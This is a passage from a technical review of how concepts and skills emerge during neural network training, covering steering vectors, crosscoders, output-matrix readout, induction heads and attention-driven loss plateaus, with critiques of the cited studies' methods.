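and s is the number of concepts. Take two concepts with μ = 1 and μ = 2 and spreads of 0.05. Then a is about 0.5 for the weaker one and 2.0 for the stronger, so the model learns the stronger concept four times as fast. More variety in the data also speeds up learning. This explains the order in which the diffusion model learned its concepts, and why progress slows near the end. It also produces bent paths with no sudden change at all, because each output moves fastest at the very start.

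The single-layer network cannot produce a detour because each concept develops independently. To model the detour, Yang and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that computes Wx, where W = UUᵀ. The entry wₖₚ is the influence of requested concept p on output concept k. If the network copies its input perfectly, W has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

Let concept 1 be colour, with a₁ = 0.5, and concept 2 be size, with a₂ = 2. All the entries start tiny, and training proceeds in stages:

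1. Each entry wₖₚ grows in proportion to itself, at rate aₖ + aₚ. The link from size to size grows at rate 4 and the correct link from colour to colour at rate 1. The false link between size and colour grows at rate 2.5, faster than the correct link for colour.
2. If the false link happens to be positive, requesting "small" pushes the output towards blue. At the test point this looks like progress, because blue is what the prompt asked for. Yang and colleagues call it an "illusion of generalizing".
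3. Once the link from size to size reaches about 0.77, the false link starts to shrink. The output loses its accidental blue and swings back towards the small red training cluster, and the test loss rises.
4. The correct link for colour finally becomes large, and the output moves to small blue.

The test loss therefore falls, rises and falls again, while the training loss falls throughout. With more than two concepts the cycle can repeat, although Yang and colleagues had to choose the random seed to get three or four descents. The effect is strongest when the data have few dimensions. In 64 dimensions the fall in test loss slows for a while but does not reverse.

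To test the prediction, Yang and colleagues again trained diffusion models on the same three classes of circles. When they increased the colour contrast, the order of learning reversed. The path bent temporarily towards the concept with the stronger signal, and the error in concept space fell, rose and fell again. This is reasonably good support for a theory that simplifies an image generator to a matrix. However, in the theory the false link is as likely to start negative as positive, so roughly half of all runs should lack the misleading early progress. Separate curves for each seed could have shown whether they do, but the curves average five seeds.

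The theory also bears on whether the ability appears suddenly. Leaving out a small interaction term, Yang and colleagues' equation for a correct link reduces to

dwₖₖ/dt = 2aₖ·wₖₖ(1 − wₖₖ)

This is the same S-shaped growth as in the alternative account above, with wₖₖ in place of g. Gning and Dohmatob's equation for grokking without weight decay also has this form, so here too the logarithm of wₖₖ climbs steadily from the beginning. Park and colleagues said that a quantity rising throughout the plateau distinguishes grokking from their result, but the leading theory of this task contains such a quantity.

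Yang and colleagues call the successive stages "phase transitions", again without a large-system limit. Their model also leaves out much of the original finding. It has no separate module for reading the prompt, so it cannot reproduce the second phase, in which training improves that module. The model can fail when a false link grows too large and drives a correct one to zero before the correct one can develop. But with that link at zero, no prompt, however strong, would have any effect along that path, whereas the circle models that failed with ordinary prompts did respond to interventions.

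### From circles to language models

All these results come from models that generate images, or from simplified versions of them. Park and colleagues state their hypothesis for generative models in general, but applying it to language models is a conjecture. They acknowledge that the concepts they studied are simple, and that real concepts are often hierarchical or consist of relations between things.

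The evidence they cite from language models concerns a different point. Models that had done badly on BIG-Bench tasks improved greatly when researchers prompted them to reason step by step. This shows that a finished model can do more than a plain prompt brings out, but not how fast the ability formed during training.

Some parts of the experiment would also have to be redefined for text. Concept signal is a derivative, which is undefined for text because text changes in whole words. One substitute might be the amount by which knowing a concept lowers the next-token loss, which would probably give anger a stronger signal than tense in a letter where nearly every sentence is hostile. Overprompting has no exact counterpart because changing "angry" to "extremely angry" doesn't multiply the prompt's effect on the model by a known amount. Latent intervention is easier to adapt, because researchers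 can add a concept direction to a language model's activations at any checkpoint and measure a continuous change in next-token probabilities.

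## When concepts become usable inside language models

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, ran such a test on Crystal, an open language model with about 7 billion weights. For most of training, adding an anger direction to the model's activations had no notable effect on its replies, but about 68% of the way through, the effect rose sharply. Crystal could express anger when prompted before this steering could bring it out. This is the reverse of the circle experiment, where interventions worked before ordinary prompts did.

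### Steering Crystal towards anger

To find the anger direction, the researchers gave each checkpoint 256 pairs of short scenarios written by ChatGPT. In each pair, one scenario would make someone angry and the other suited a different emotion. Every prompt also named its emotion, with endings such as "The intensity of anger is:", so the direction may partly represent the word "anger". In each layer, the researchers subtracted one prompt's last-token activations from the other's within each pair, then rescaled the differences. The anger direction v is the first principal component of these rescaled differences, the unit vector along which they vary most.

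They then added the direction to the ten highest of the model's 32 layers while it answered a message:

h(ℓ) ← h(ℓ) + 40·v(ℓ)

ChatGPT rated how angry each answer was. A score of 10 meant the answer was as angry as the steered answer from CrystalChat, the finished chat version of the model.

In one study, researchers tested six emotions: anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. Anger and fear became steerable at earlier checkpoints than sadness, surprise and disgust. Results for those last three were still inconclusive at the end of training.

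The researchers also compared each emotion's direction in layer 28 across checkpoints using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity dropped suddenly near the checkpoint where steering began to work, and it tended to drop earlier for emotions that became steerable earlier. This fits an internal reorganisation, but a principal component has no natural sign, since v and −v describe the same axis. If the sign flips between checkpoints, the similarity drops even if the axis hasn't moved.

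Other internal measures changed more slowly. The activations for anger scenarios barely lined up with the anger direction in any layer before 48% of training, but lined up strongly in the higher layers after 68%. The first principal component also accounted for a growing share of the differences during training, so at least one relevant quantity seems to have built up gradually.

### How sharp the rise was

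She and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 15,000 steps, which is about 7% of the run, or roughly 65 billion tokens at the batch size they list. So the rise could have taken a few hundred steps or most of that interval. It was also observed in only one training run, because the study's random seeds varied the analysis and not the model's training.

The researchers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue before testing it, because an untuned checkpoint answered an insult with text about a band's new track. But this fine-tuning may make a checkpoint look more steerable just because it picks up dialogue more easily. Fine-tuning changed scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, by less than three points at every checkpoint, so it probably added little knowledge. These scores don't show how fine-tuning affected steering.

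The fixed steering strength is a bigger problem. Since v has length 1, a push of 40 is half the length of an activation of length 80, but only a tenth of one of length 400. If activations were small early in training, the push may have garbled the text. On commonsense questions, steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones, so the early push did have an effect. Either an oversized push or a direction that was mostly noise would lower early accuracy. The paper is also inconsistent about the strength, giving 40 for all experiments in one place and about 10 as the best value for Crystal in another.

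In sample answers from the finished chat model, adding the happiness direction at strength 40 to the top seven layers had no visible effect, but adding it to the top eleven produced gushing replies. The anger direction produced abuse at seven layers. Because emotions can need different amounts of steering, two of them could become steerable at different checkpoints under a fixed amount even if their directions had strengthened at the same pace. Until someone repeats the test at several strengths, the different times at which the six emotions became steerable are weak evidence of separate transitions.

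ChatGPT's ratings may add another cut-off, because a garbled reply and a calm one can both score low for anger. Such judgements make it hard to date the start of steerability precisely, as She and colleagues acknowledge. The commonsense tests need no judge, but on the two ARC datasets steering helped only at the final checkpoint, so those results can't show how fast its effect grew.

### Steering in the first percent of training

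A later study avoided both the fine-tuning and the fixed strength, and found steerability almost at the start of training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. They looked for directions for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Instead of giving instructions, they described a fictional character called Alex and let the raw model continue the text. A judge model selected the continuations that were coherent and showed the trait. The researchers took the difference in average activations between these and texts showing the opposite trait as the direction v, and steered with

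h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where μ is the average length of the activations in that layer of the checkpoint being steered. The push is therefore always the same fraction c of a typical activation.

Steering already worked 0.22% of the way through pretraining, after 12 billion of more than 5 trillion tokens. By then the direction for evil had about its full effect, while the direction for humor barely worked even at the end of pretraining. In Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, the directions were present at the earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through.

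These results make it unlikely that language models generally become steerable late in training. They don't show what delayed steering in Crystal, because the two studies use different models, traits and layers, and differ in how they find the direction and scale the push. Repeating the Crystal experiment with a scaled push would be an easy way to test whether scaling explains the delay.

The results also don't show a sudden start. Before 0.22%, the model's text was too incoherent to yield a direction, so the curve begins at the first point where one could be measured. Each direction's similarity to its final version rose steadily from about 0.3 at the earliest usable checkpoint, and most of the refinement came early in training. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the early version was already related to the final one. It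 could also steer the finished chat model.

### Why prompting can work before steering

The order may be reversed in Crystal because ordinary prompting was an easier test there than in the circle experiment. The circle prompt required a combination the model had not seen, whereas angry text is common on the web and a model can continue it using familiar phrases. Steering tests whether one fixed direction, added to any text, makes it angrier. Neither experiment supports a general rule about which ability comes first.

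The anger examples may also have had no common direction at early checkpoints. For example, the model might have represented anger at an insult and anger at an injustice differently. Each representation could help it continue a suitable prompt, but averaging or decomposing the examples would give a poor direction for both. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better on datasets in which the activation differences from individual pairs point the same way. The growing share of the first principal component in Crystal fits this explanation.

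Alternatively, the direction may have existed but had little influence on the choice of words. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied each model's output matrix to activations from earlier layers and checked how often this gave the right next token. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, the best score for a concept correlated with how well steering worked, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

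A concept can be present in a model and still score poorly on this measure. On geography questions, a small extra network recovered the right answer from Gemma-2-2B's activations every time, while the output matrix alone recovered it at most 28% of the time. The extra network may have computed part of the answer itself. But steering had no effect at the middle layer, where such networks could already recover most answers and the output matrix could recover none. Alignment with the output matrix should matter especially in Crystal, because She and colleagues intervened in the top layers, where little computation remains before the output. Billa studied finished models, so nobody has shown that poor alignment caused the delay during Crystal's training.

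### Following features through pretraining

Steering experiments follow a few concepts that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Dictionaries trained separately on each checkpoint are hard to compare, so several groups use a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for all checkpoints but lets each feature's direction and length change between them. A feature that is absent early in training has a length near zero at those checkpoints.

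In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders on a series of pretraining checkpoints. Most features began to form around one particular point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. They describe an early phase of statistical learning followed by a phase of feature learning. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders and also report clear thresholds in training time at which features in several subject areas appear.

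When many features start to form at the same point in training, that is evidence of a sharp onset, but they could still grow slowly afterwards. The methods can also make gradual growth look sudden. The crosscoder of Ge and colleagues has a gate that removes any contribution below a learned cut-off, so a feature that grows steadily can seem to switch on. The length of a feature's direction has no such cut-off, so it is a better measure of how fast the feature grows.

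*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracked features for subject–verb agreement in the middle layer of three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. This rise took place within the first 1.5% of the run, but the amount of text the model had trained on grew thirtyfold during it. The model learned some kinds of agreement by about 1 billion tokens and harder ones later.

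Bayazit and colleagues identified the features that mattered by estimating how much setting each one to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then compared the size of this effect across checkpoints. The examples below are from Pythia, and each row sums to about 100%.

| What the feature responds to | Share of effect at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
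|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The word fragment "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The model seems to have relied first on word fragments and later on more grammatical categories. The table also shows that the model can stop using a feature and later return to it. Comparing three checkpoints can't show how quickly these changes happened. In OLMo, accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Accuracy can therefore rise sharply near the start of a much longer internal change.

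### Geometry and the onset of a skill

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, looked for sharp changes in the overall geometry of the activations. They trained transformers with one to three layers on a set of 25,000 artificial sentences labelled with roles, such as who performs an action and who undergoes it. One measure was the curvature of the loss. Another was the intrinsic dimension of the activations, the number of independent ways in which they vary locally:

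dimension = 1 / average of log(r₂/r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the average logarithm is 0.25, the dimension is 4.

During training, the curvature fell and the dimension rose and then levelled off. Aljaafari and colleagues treat the point where the two curves cross as a phase transition. The crossing came at about step 5,000 in the largest model and after step 30,000 in the smallest. But it is a poor way to date a change, because the two quantities have different units and rescaling either would move the crossing.

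Aljaafari and colleagues found that language models' predictions of semantic roles improved quickly and levelled off early. The results from probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from the activations, kept changing long afterwards. They conclude that abstraction arises through phase transitions and not gradually, but this long period of change doesn't fit that conclusion well. They acknowledge that they found correlations and did not test causes.

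Research on character counting comes closer to linking an internal structure with a skill. In fixed-width text, a model must predict a line break when the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve, a simple kind of manifold, in activation space. Attention heads then combine this count with the line width to estimate how much room is left.

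Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer on artificial text to find out when such a curve forms. The model changed quickly, driven mainly by the appearance of the counting curve, and began to predict line breaks accurately at the same time. Chaudhari also removed the part of activation space that represents the count. This had no effect early in training, but it damaged the predictions more and more as the curve took its final shape.

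This is some of the better evidence for an internal change as sudden as the behavioural one, because the structure, its causal role and the skill all developed together. But the causal role grew progressively, so the change was fast but not instantaneous. The evidence also comes from a single small model trained for one task, so it doesn't show that concepts such as anger develop this way in a general language model. Chaudhari found that starting from smaller weights slowed the transition, so its timing depends on the training set-up as well as the skill.

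### When the output layer learns to use the activations

Even if the activations contain the right information, the model needs an output matrix that can turn it into a word. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, show that this matrix develops on its own schedule. It has one row wᵥ for each token v, and the token's score is h·wᵥ, where h is the final activation. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model therefore prefers "are" to "is" if

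h · (w_are − w_is) > 0.

The activation may clearly distinguish plural from singular subjects along one direction, but this has no effect on the choice if the two rows do not yet differ along that direction.

He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the matrix instead of to activations. In three sizes of Pythia, the matrix reorganised most strongly between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through pretraining. Around the same time, its rows began to separate broad word categories, such as nouns for animals. In OLMo-2-7B, the reorganisation peaked between 1% and 3% of the way through, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

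At step 512, a probe on the final activations of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could detect almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between verb forms was still at chance. The researchers also tried output matrices from other intermediate checkpoints, and even the best did no better than chance.

At step 1,000, by contrast, a smaller Pythia model seemed to benefit from a later matrix. Using the matrix from the final checkpoint raised its accuracy on verbs from 80% to 92.5%. But accuracy fell to 57% when He and colleagues first rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible, so the gain depends on how one lines up the two checkpoints. On ordinary text, later matrices improved predictions from early activations even after such a rotation.

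To test whether the output matrix's learning speed causes the gap, the researchers trained small models with 31 million weights that differed only in that matrix's learning rate. When they raised the rate from a quarter of normal to four times normal, the matrix's features typically peaked at step 32 instead of step 128. The gap between what a probe could read about the next word's frequency class and what the model could express also closed sooner. The final losses were within 0.06 of each other. Each setting had only one run, but this is better evidence of cause than a correlation between checkpoints.

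Part of the jump that Bayazit and colleagues found may reflect the model learning to express a distinction that its activations already carried. Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose during the same early period in which its output matrix reorganised, but the middle-layer activations changed too, so the matrix can't explain the whole jump. Using a continuous metric such as log-probability doesn't remove the matrix's effect, because the probabilities also depend on it. It is less clear whether the matrix can explain the grammar lags that Muckatira and colleagues measured, because familiar and unfamiliar phrases share the same verb rows in the matrix.

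### What a prompt can miss

Prompting an intermediate checkpoint can therefore miss an ability it already has. For example, a developer watching for an evil persona might count how often a checkpoint adopts one when prompted. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that this rate did not track how strongly the model could be steered. Directions from checkpoints with a low rate could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

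Using a single internal test instead of prompts would also produce errors. In Crystal, the steering test missed an ability that prompts had revealed. A probe can make the opposite error by detecting information that the model cannot yet use, as it would have at step 512 of Pythia's training.

He and colleagues recommend reporting the model's own answers alongside the results from a probe and from other checkpoints' output matrices. The probe also needs a baseline from the untrained network, to show how much a classifier could decode before any learning. For steering, it would also help to plot a separate curve for each of several strengths, scaled to the size of the activations. These checks matter most in the first few percent of pretraining. Once the output matrix has reorganised, each checkpoint's activations are best decoded with its own matrix or a neighbouring one, and on several tasks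 the model's answers become as accurate as the probe's.

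## Attention patterns as the bottleneck

A model lacks a skill if its attention heads don't bring the right information to the position where it makes the prediction, even if its output matrix works. Baherwani and colleagues argue that some abilities appear abruptly in language models because several heads learn a useful attention pattern at about the same time, and the rest of the network can already use the information they deliver. The best-understood example is the induction head, which lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text.

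### Two heads that need each other

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism made of two attention heads in different layers. Take the text "plim red dax green plim", in which each made-up word comes before a colour, and count every word as one token. The next word should be "red", and the model gets there in three steps:

1. A **previous-token head** in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies a record of that token forward. Position 2 now holds "red" together with a mark that means "preceded by plim".
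2. An **induction head** in a later layer compares the current token, the "plim" at position 5, with these marks. The mark at position 2 matches.
3. The induction head copies the token at position 2 to the output, which raises the score of "red".

Neither head can do this alone. Without the marks, the induction head could only match the earlier "plim" itself, and would copy "plim" again. If the induction head is missing, the mark at position 2 never affects the prediction at position 5. A previous-token head is somewhat useful by itself in ordinary text, because two words predict the next one better than one does, but that doesn't help with words the model has never seen.

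A half-built pair achieves little, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there are five positions, and the attention score for the right one is m·q, where m is the strength of the mark and q is how strongly the induction head responds to it. The other four score zero. If m and q are both at their final strength of 2.5, softmax gives the right position 99% of the attention. If either is zero, the right position gets 20%, the same as each of the others. It gets 21% when both are at a tenth of their final strength, and 54% when both are at half.

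The weights contain a general rule, to find what followed the current token last time, so the model can connect "plim" with "red" even though only the prompt links them. Some induction heads also match by meaning. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found one that handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. When the model had to supply the number, about 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines with the same combination. This comes close to concept manipulation, since the label depends on two concepts at once and only the prompt defines it, but the example is a single hand-picked head in a fully trained model.

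### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which is large if the model uses the earlier text well. In models with at least two layers, this difference stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens, then reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot feed one head's output into a later head, showed none of these changes.

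To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job. They mixed each position's key with the key before it:

new key at j = σ(α)·key at j + (1 − σ(α))·key at j−1

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, a head can match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

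This is strong evidence for small models. For the large ones, Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints and did not experiment with switching heads off. They note that another change, such as learning to combine layers in general, might have produced both the heads and the improvement. The window is also wider than it looks on a plot of the whole run, because the amount of text the model had trained on doubled within it.

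Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested directly whether the interaction between parts produces the jump. They trained two-layer transformers to label an image of a handwritten character by finding the same character earlier in the sequence. The models first learned to guess between the two available labels, stayed at 50% accuracy for a long time, and then quickly reached almost 100%. They then repeated the training with some parts of the mechanism held at their ideal values. When a model had to learn only how to copy the label, its loss fell smoothly from the start. The same was roughly true when it had to learn only how to match marks. When it had to learn both the marks and the matching, the plateau returned. So parts that each improve smoothly can together produce a sudden jump, at least in this small task.

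### Attention to grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found that attention changed suddenly before behaviour changed. They trained BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a noun to the adjective that describes it. For each relation, Chen and colleagues measured how often a word attended most strongly to the right grammatical partner in the head best suited to that relation.

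This score spiked at a consistent point in all three seeds, at the start of a steep drop in the loss between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on the BLiMP grammar pairs took off later in the same drop. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures. To find out whether the model needed this kind of attention, they added a term to the loss:

L = L(hidden words) + λ · (total attention between grammatical partners)

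A positive λ penalises such attention, and a negative one rewards it. These are the averages after 100,000 steps:

| Attention between grammatical partners | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

The permanent penalty removed the jump in grammar and lowered accuracy by seven points. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain this drop, because rewarding the attention raised the overall loss more and left grammar intact. But accuracy was still 67%, well above chance, so the models learned a good deal of grammar some other way. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of attention is necessary for complex grammar, a slightly stronger claim than the table supports.

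### Fifty Pythia runs

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same link in ordinary next-token models. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. In their main task, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model has to supply that token. The **point of emergence** is the first checkpoint at which the right token is also the most probable one. To find it without testing all 154 checkpoints, they used binary search, which assumes that a model doesn't go back to a wrong answer later, and they report that this assumption held.

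All the runs with 160 million or 410 million weights learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did, in line with the variation between seeds that Zhao and colleagues had reported. Runs of the same size also learned it at very different steps, though larger models learned it earlier on average. In the run shown in detail, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Over the same interval, one head changed from nearly uniform attention to the previous-token pattern, and another began attending to the token the model had to copy.

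The researchers then tested whether these patterns accounted for the jump. They ran the prompt through the checkpoint after the jump, saved each head's attention pattern, and inserted it into the checkpoint before the jump, leaving the values and everything else unchanged. They first did this one head at a time, ranked the heads by how much each raised the probability of the right token, and then inserted the top 16 patterns together. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's performance. Inserting fewer patterns improved it less, so the change was spread over several heads.

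Three further tasks gave similar results:

| Task | What the model has to do | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| In-context repetition | Complete "atten" with "tion" after the whole word has appeared earlier | Emerged early, even in small models |
| Pattern completion | Continue a numbered list | Emerged abruptly, and sooner in larger models |
| Indirect object identification | Work out that John is giving something to Mary, when both names have appeared | Missing from most runs of around 124 million weights |

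In the last task, one head moved most of its attention from "John" to "Mary" at the jump. Here, training corrected a pattern the model already had.

### Sixteen bits

Nobody can say in advance which attention pattern is correct for ordinary text. Baherwani and colleagues therefore built a task in which the data determine it. The input x is a list of 16 random bits, and the model has to produce 16 output bits

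y = A·x (mod 2)

where A is a fixed table of zeros and ones with three ones in each row. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of its three relevant input bits are 1. To learn a row, the model has to find the right three bits out of 560 possible sets of three.

A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this in stages. The total loss stayed flat, dropped, and went flat again, and each drop came from one output bit. Until the model finds the right inputs for a bit, it can only guess, which gives a loss of 0.69 for that bit. Learning one row of A therefore lowers the average loss over the 16 outputs by about 0.04. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the attention of two heads went from roughly uniform to concentrated on the inputs in one row. Different seeds learned the rows in different orders.

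In the most informative experiment, the researchers added c·A to the attention scores before the softmax, which pushed every head towards the relevant bits. The plateaus vanished and the model learned almost immediately. In a harder version with eight relevant bits per output, an unaided model made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, while a model with the added bias finished learning in under 1,000. Computing the answer was evidently easy once the right bits reached the right position.

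This task exaggerates the problem, though. If a head attends to only two of the three relevant bits, the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the model's predictions are still no better than chance. A partly correct pattern therefore barely helps training. In language, attending to roughly the right part of a sentence usually improves the prediction a little.

A second artificial task partly answers this objection. It uses cellular automata, in which a lookup table determines each cell's value from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The model had to work out from the preceding rows which of up to 256 tables applied. The attention pattern it needed was simple and local, but longer rows still produced longer plateaus. With 512 cells per row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention, the plateau lasted about 100 steps whatever the row length.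 *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads. A likely reason is that when attention starts out uniform, each position gets less weight in a longer context, falling from 6% with 16 positions to 0.2% with 512.

Models with more attention heads learned both tasks faster. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so a model with more heads finds one sooner. This might explain why larger Pythia models learn earlier, but those models also differ in depth and width. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed learned mixture of positions, learned the 16-bit task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the cellular automata.

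### What changes during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied the internals of small transformers while the loss was flat. In their main task, a model with one layer and one attention head reads 16 numbers and writes out the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input beginning 3, 5, 9, the output begins 3, 8, 14.

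The model quickly learned to copy the first number, which requires no addition. For the rest, it mostly repeated one token. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens matched the token that followed. Its internal vectors at different output positions had also become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, so later layers had little information to tell the positions apart.

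To see whether anything useful was happening, Gopalani and Hu measured

attention progress = attention on the correct positions / attention on all positions

using absolute values, because attention weights in this model could be negative. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely moved, but attention progress rose noticeably. It went from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run, more gradually than either loss or accuracy.

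That is hidden gradual progress in the same sense as in grokking. As with Nanda and colleagues' measures for modular addition, researchers need to know the final solution to compute this one. The evidence that it tracks something important comes from further experiments. Gopalani and Hu found that multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. They also gave new networks some of the final weights from the start. Networks given the final attention and embedding weights learned the rest quickly and without a significant plateau, but the plateau remained in those given the final MLP or only the final embeddings. This comparison justifies calling attention the bottleneck, because supplying other parts of the solution didn't help in the same way.

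The gradual rise may be partly due to the type of attention, since the main experiments left out the softmax. Lavie and colleagues' theory, which concerns the amount of data rather than training steps, predicts a first-order transition with softmax attention and a second-order transition followed by smooth change without it. But Gopalani and Hu report similar results with softmax. Still, softmax can make steady progress look abrupt. In the calculation with "plim" above, the marks and the matching can both strengthen steadily while the attention hardly changes for a long time. A plot of attention scores might therefore show a gradual change where a plot of attention weights shows a jump.

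Attention progress is harder to measure in a language model because ordinary text has no single correct pattern to compare with. Gopalani and Hu's results don't measure it, but they do show the near-parallel vectors in the first steps of Pythia's training and at the earliest checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B. In OLMo-2-7B, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights, then retrained the models through the period in which those heads form. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed the heads, and repeating those examples sped them up. Removing or repeating random examples made no difference. The heads eventually became about as strong in all versions. The influential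 examples, many of them repetitive code or markup, were spread evenly over the period, so no particular batch seems to have triggered the change. Chen, Luo and Pan infer that the heads develop steadily as training text accumulates. That is plausible, but an even spread of useful data would also fit a mechanism that gains very little at first and then grows quickly.

### The difference from grokking

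In abrupt learning, unlike in grokking, the training loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops. Gopalani and Hu drew new examples at every step, so their model had no fixed training set to memorise, and its training and test losses were nearly the same.

This distinction concerns what the model has achieved before the jump, not how fast its internals change. The two-number sums show that abrupt learning can also have a gradual build-up. The delay has a different cause, though, because a model on such a plateau has only a partial solution, such as copying the first number, and no memorised solution to replace.

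### Single prompts, wide gaps and chosen heads

The claim that language models acquire abilities abruptly through attention rests mainly on the Pythia experiments, which have three weaknesses.

Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt per task for most of their results because different prompts for the same task started to work at different steps. If a model can repeat some strings from step 10,000 and others only from step 40,000, its general ability to copy grows gradually, even though its performance on each prompt jumps. To check whether the prompts shared a mechanism, they compared the top 16 heads for pairs of copying prompts in seven runs of the 410-million-weight model. On average, 6 of the 16 were the same, compared with the one or two expected by chance, though in one run only two were. Part of the mechanism is therefore shared, but many of the selected heads may matter only for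 a particular prompt.

The checkpoints are also far apart. The 1,000 steps between two late Pythia checkpoints cover nearly as much text as the whole window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. A rise within one such gap is quick if the ability appears at step 50,000, but if it appears at step 3,000, the rise could take up a third of the training so far. The plots also show probability instead of log-probability, which can hide early improvement.

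In a separate experiment, Baherwani and colleagues did test models every ten steps. They trained new models with 160 million weights on web text for 5,000 steps, some of them after a short period of training on artificial sequences. This preparation made in-context repetition emerge earlier, but it did not consistently do so for pattern completion. Copying did not emerge in any of the models. The experiment examined when abilities appear, but the same data could also show how many steps each rise takes, which would test abruptness much better.

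The main problem is how the heads were chosen. The researchers picked the 16 heads that raised the right answer most on a prompt, then measured their combined effect on the same prompt, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Judging by the chance figures they report, they chose from about 120 to 270 heads per run, after excluding heads whose attention had moved towards the first token. A fairer test would choose heads on one prompt and test them on another, or compare them with 16 random heads.

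An inserted attention pattern can also come close to containing the answer. If a model can already copy a name, making a head attend to "Mary" largely determines which name it copies. The later checkpoint may have used its MLPs and many other heads to select that name. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the earlier model could copy but did not attend to the right name. It is weaker evidence that learning to attend was the slow part of training, as it was in the artificial tasks. Inserting the later checkpoint's MLP outputs in the same way would provide the comparison that Gopalani and Hu made in their small model.

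The heads involved at the jump also may not keep the same role later in training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, studied three models with roughly a billion active weights and found that induction heads formed within the first 2% of training, but the set of heads that first performed this function overlapped with the final set by only about a third. Some early heads later attended mainly to the first token, and other heads took over the induction function. A model can thus keep an ability while replacing much of the attention mechanism behind it, so a pattern that explains the jump may not explain how the finished model performs the task.

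## When a new skill needs several old ones

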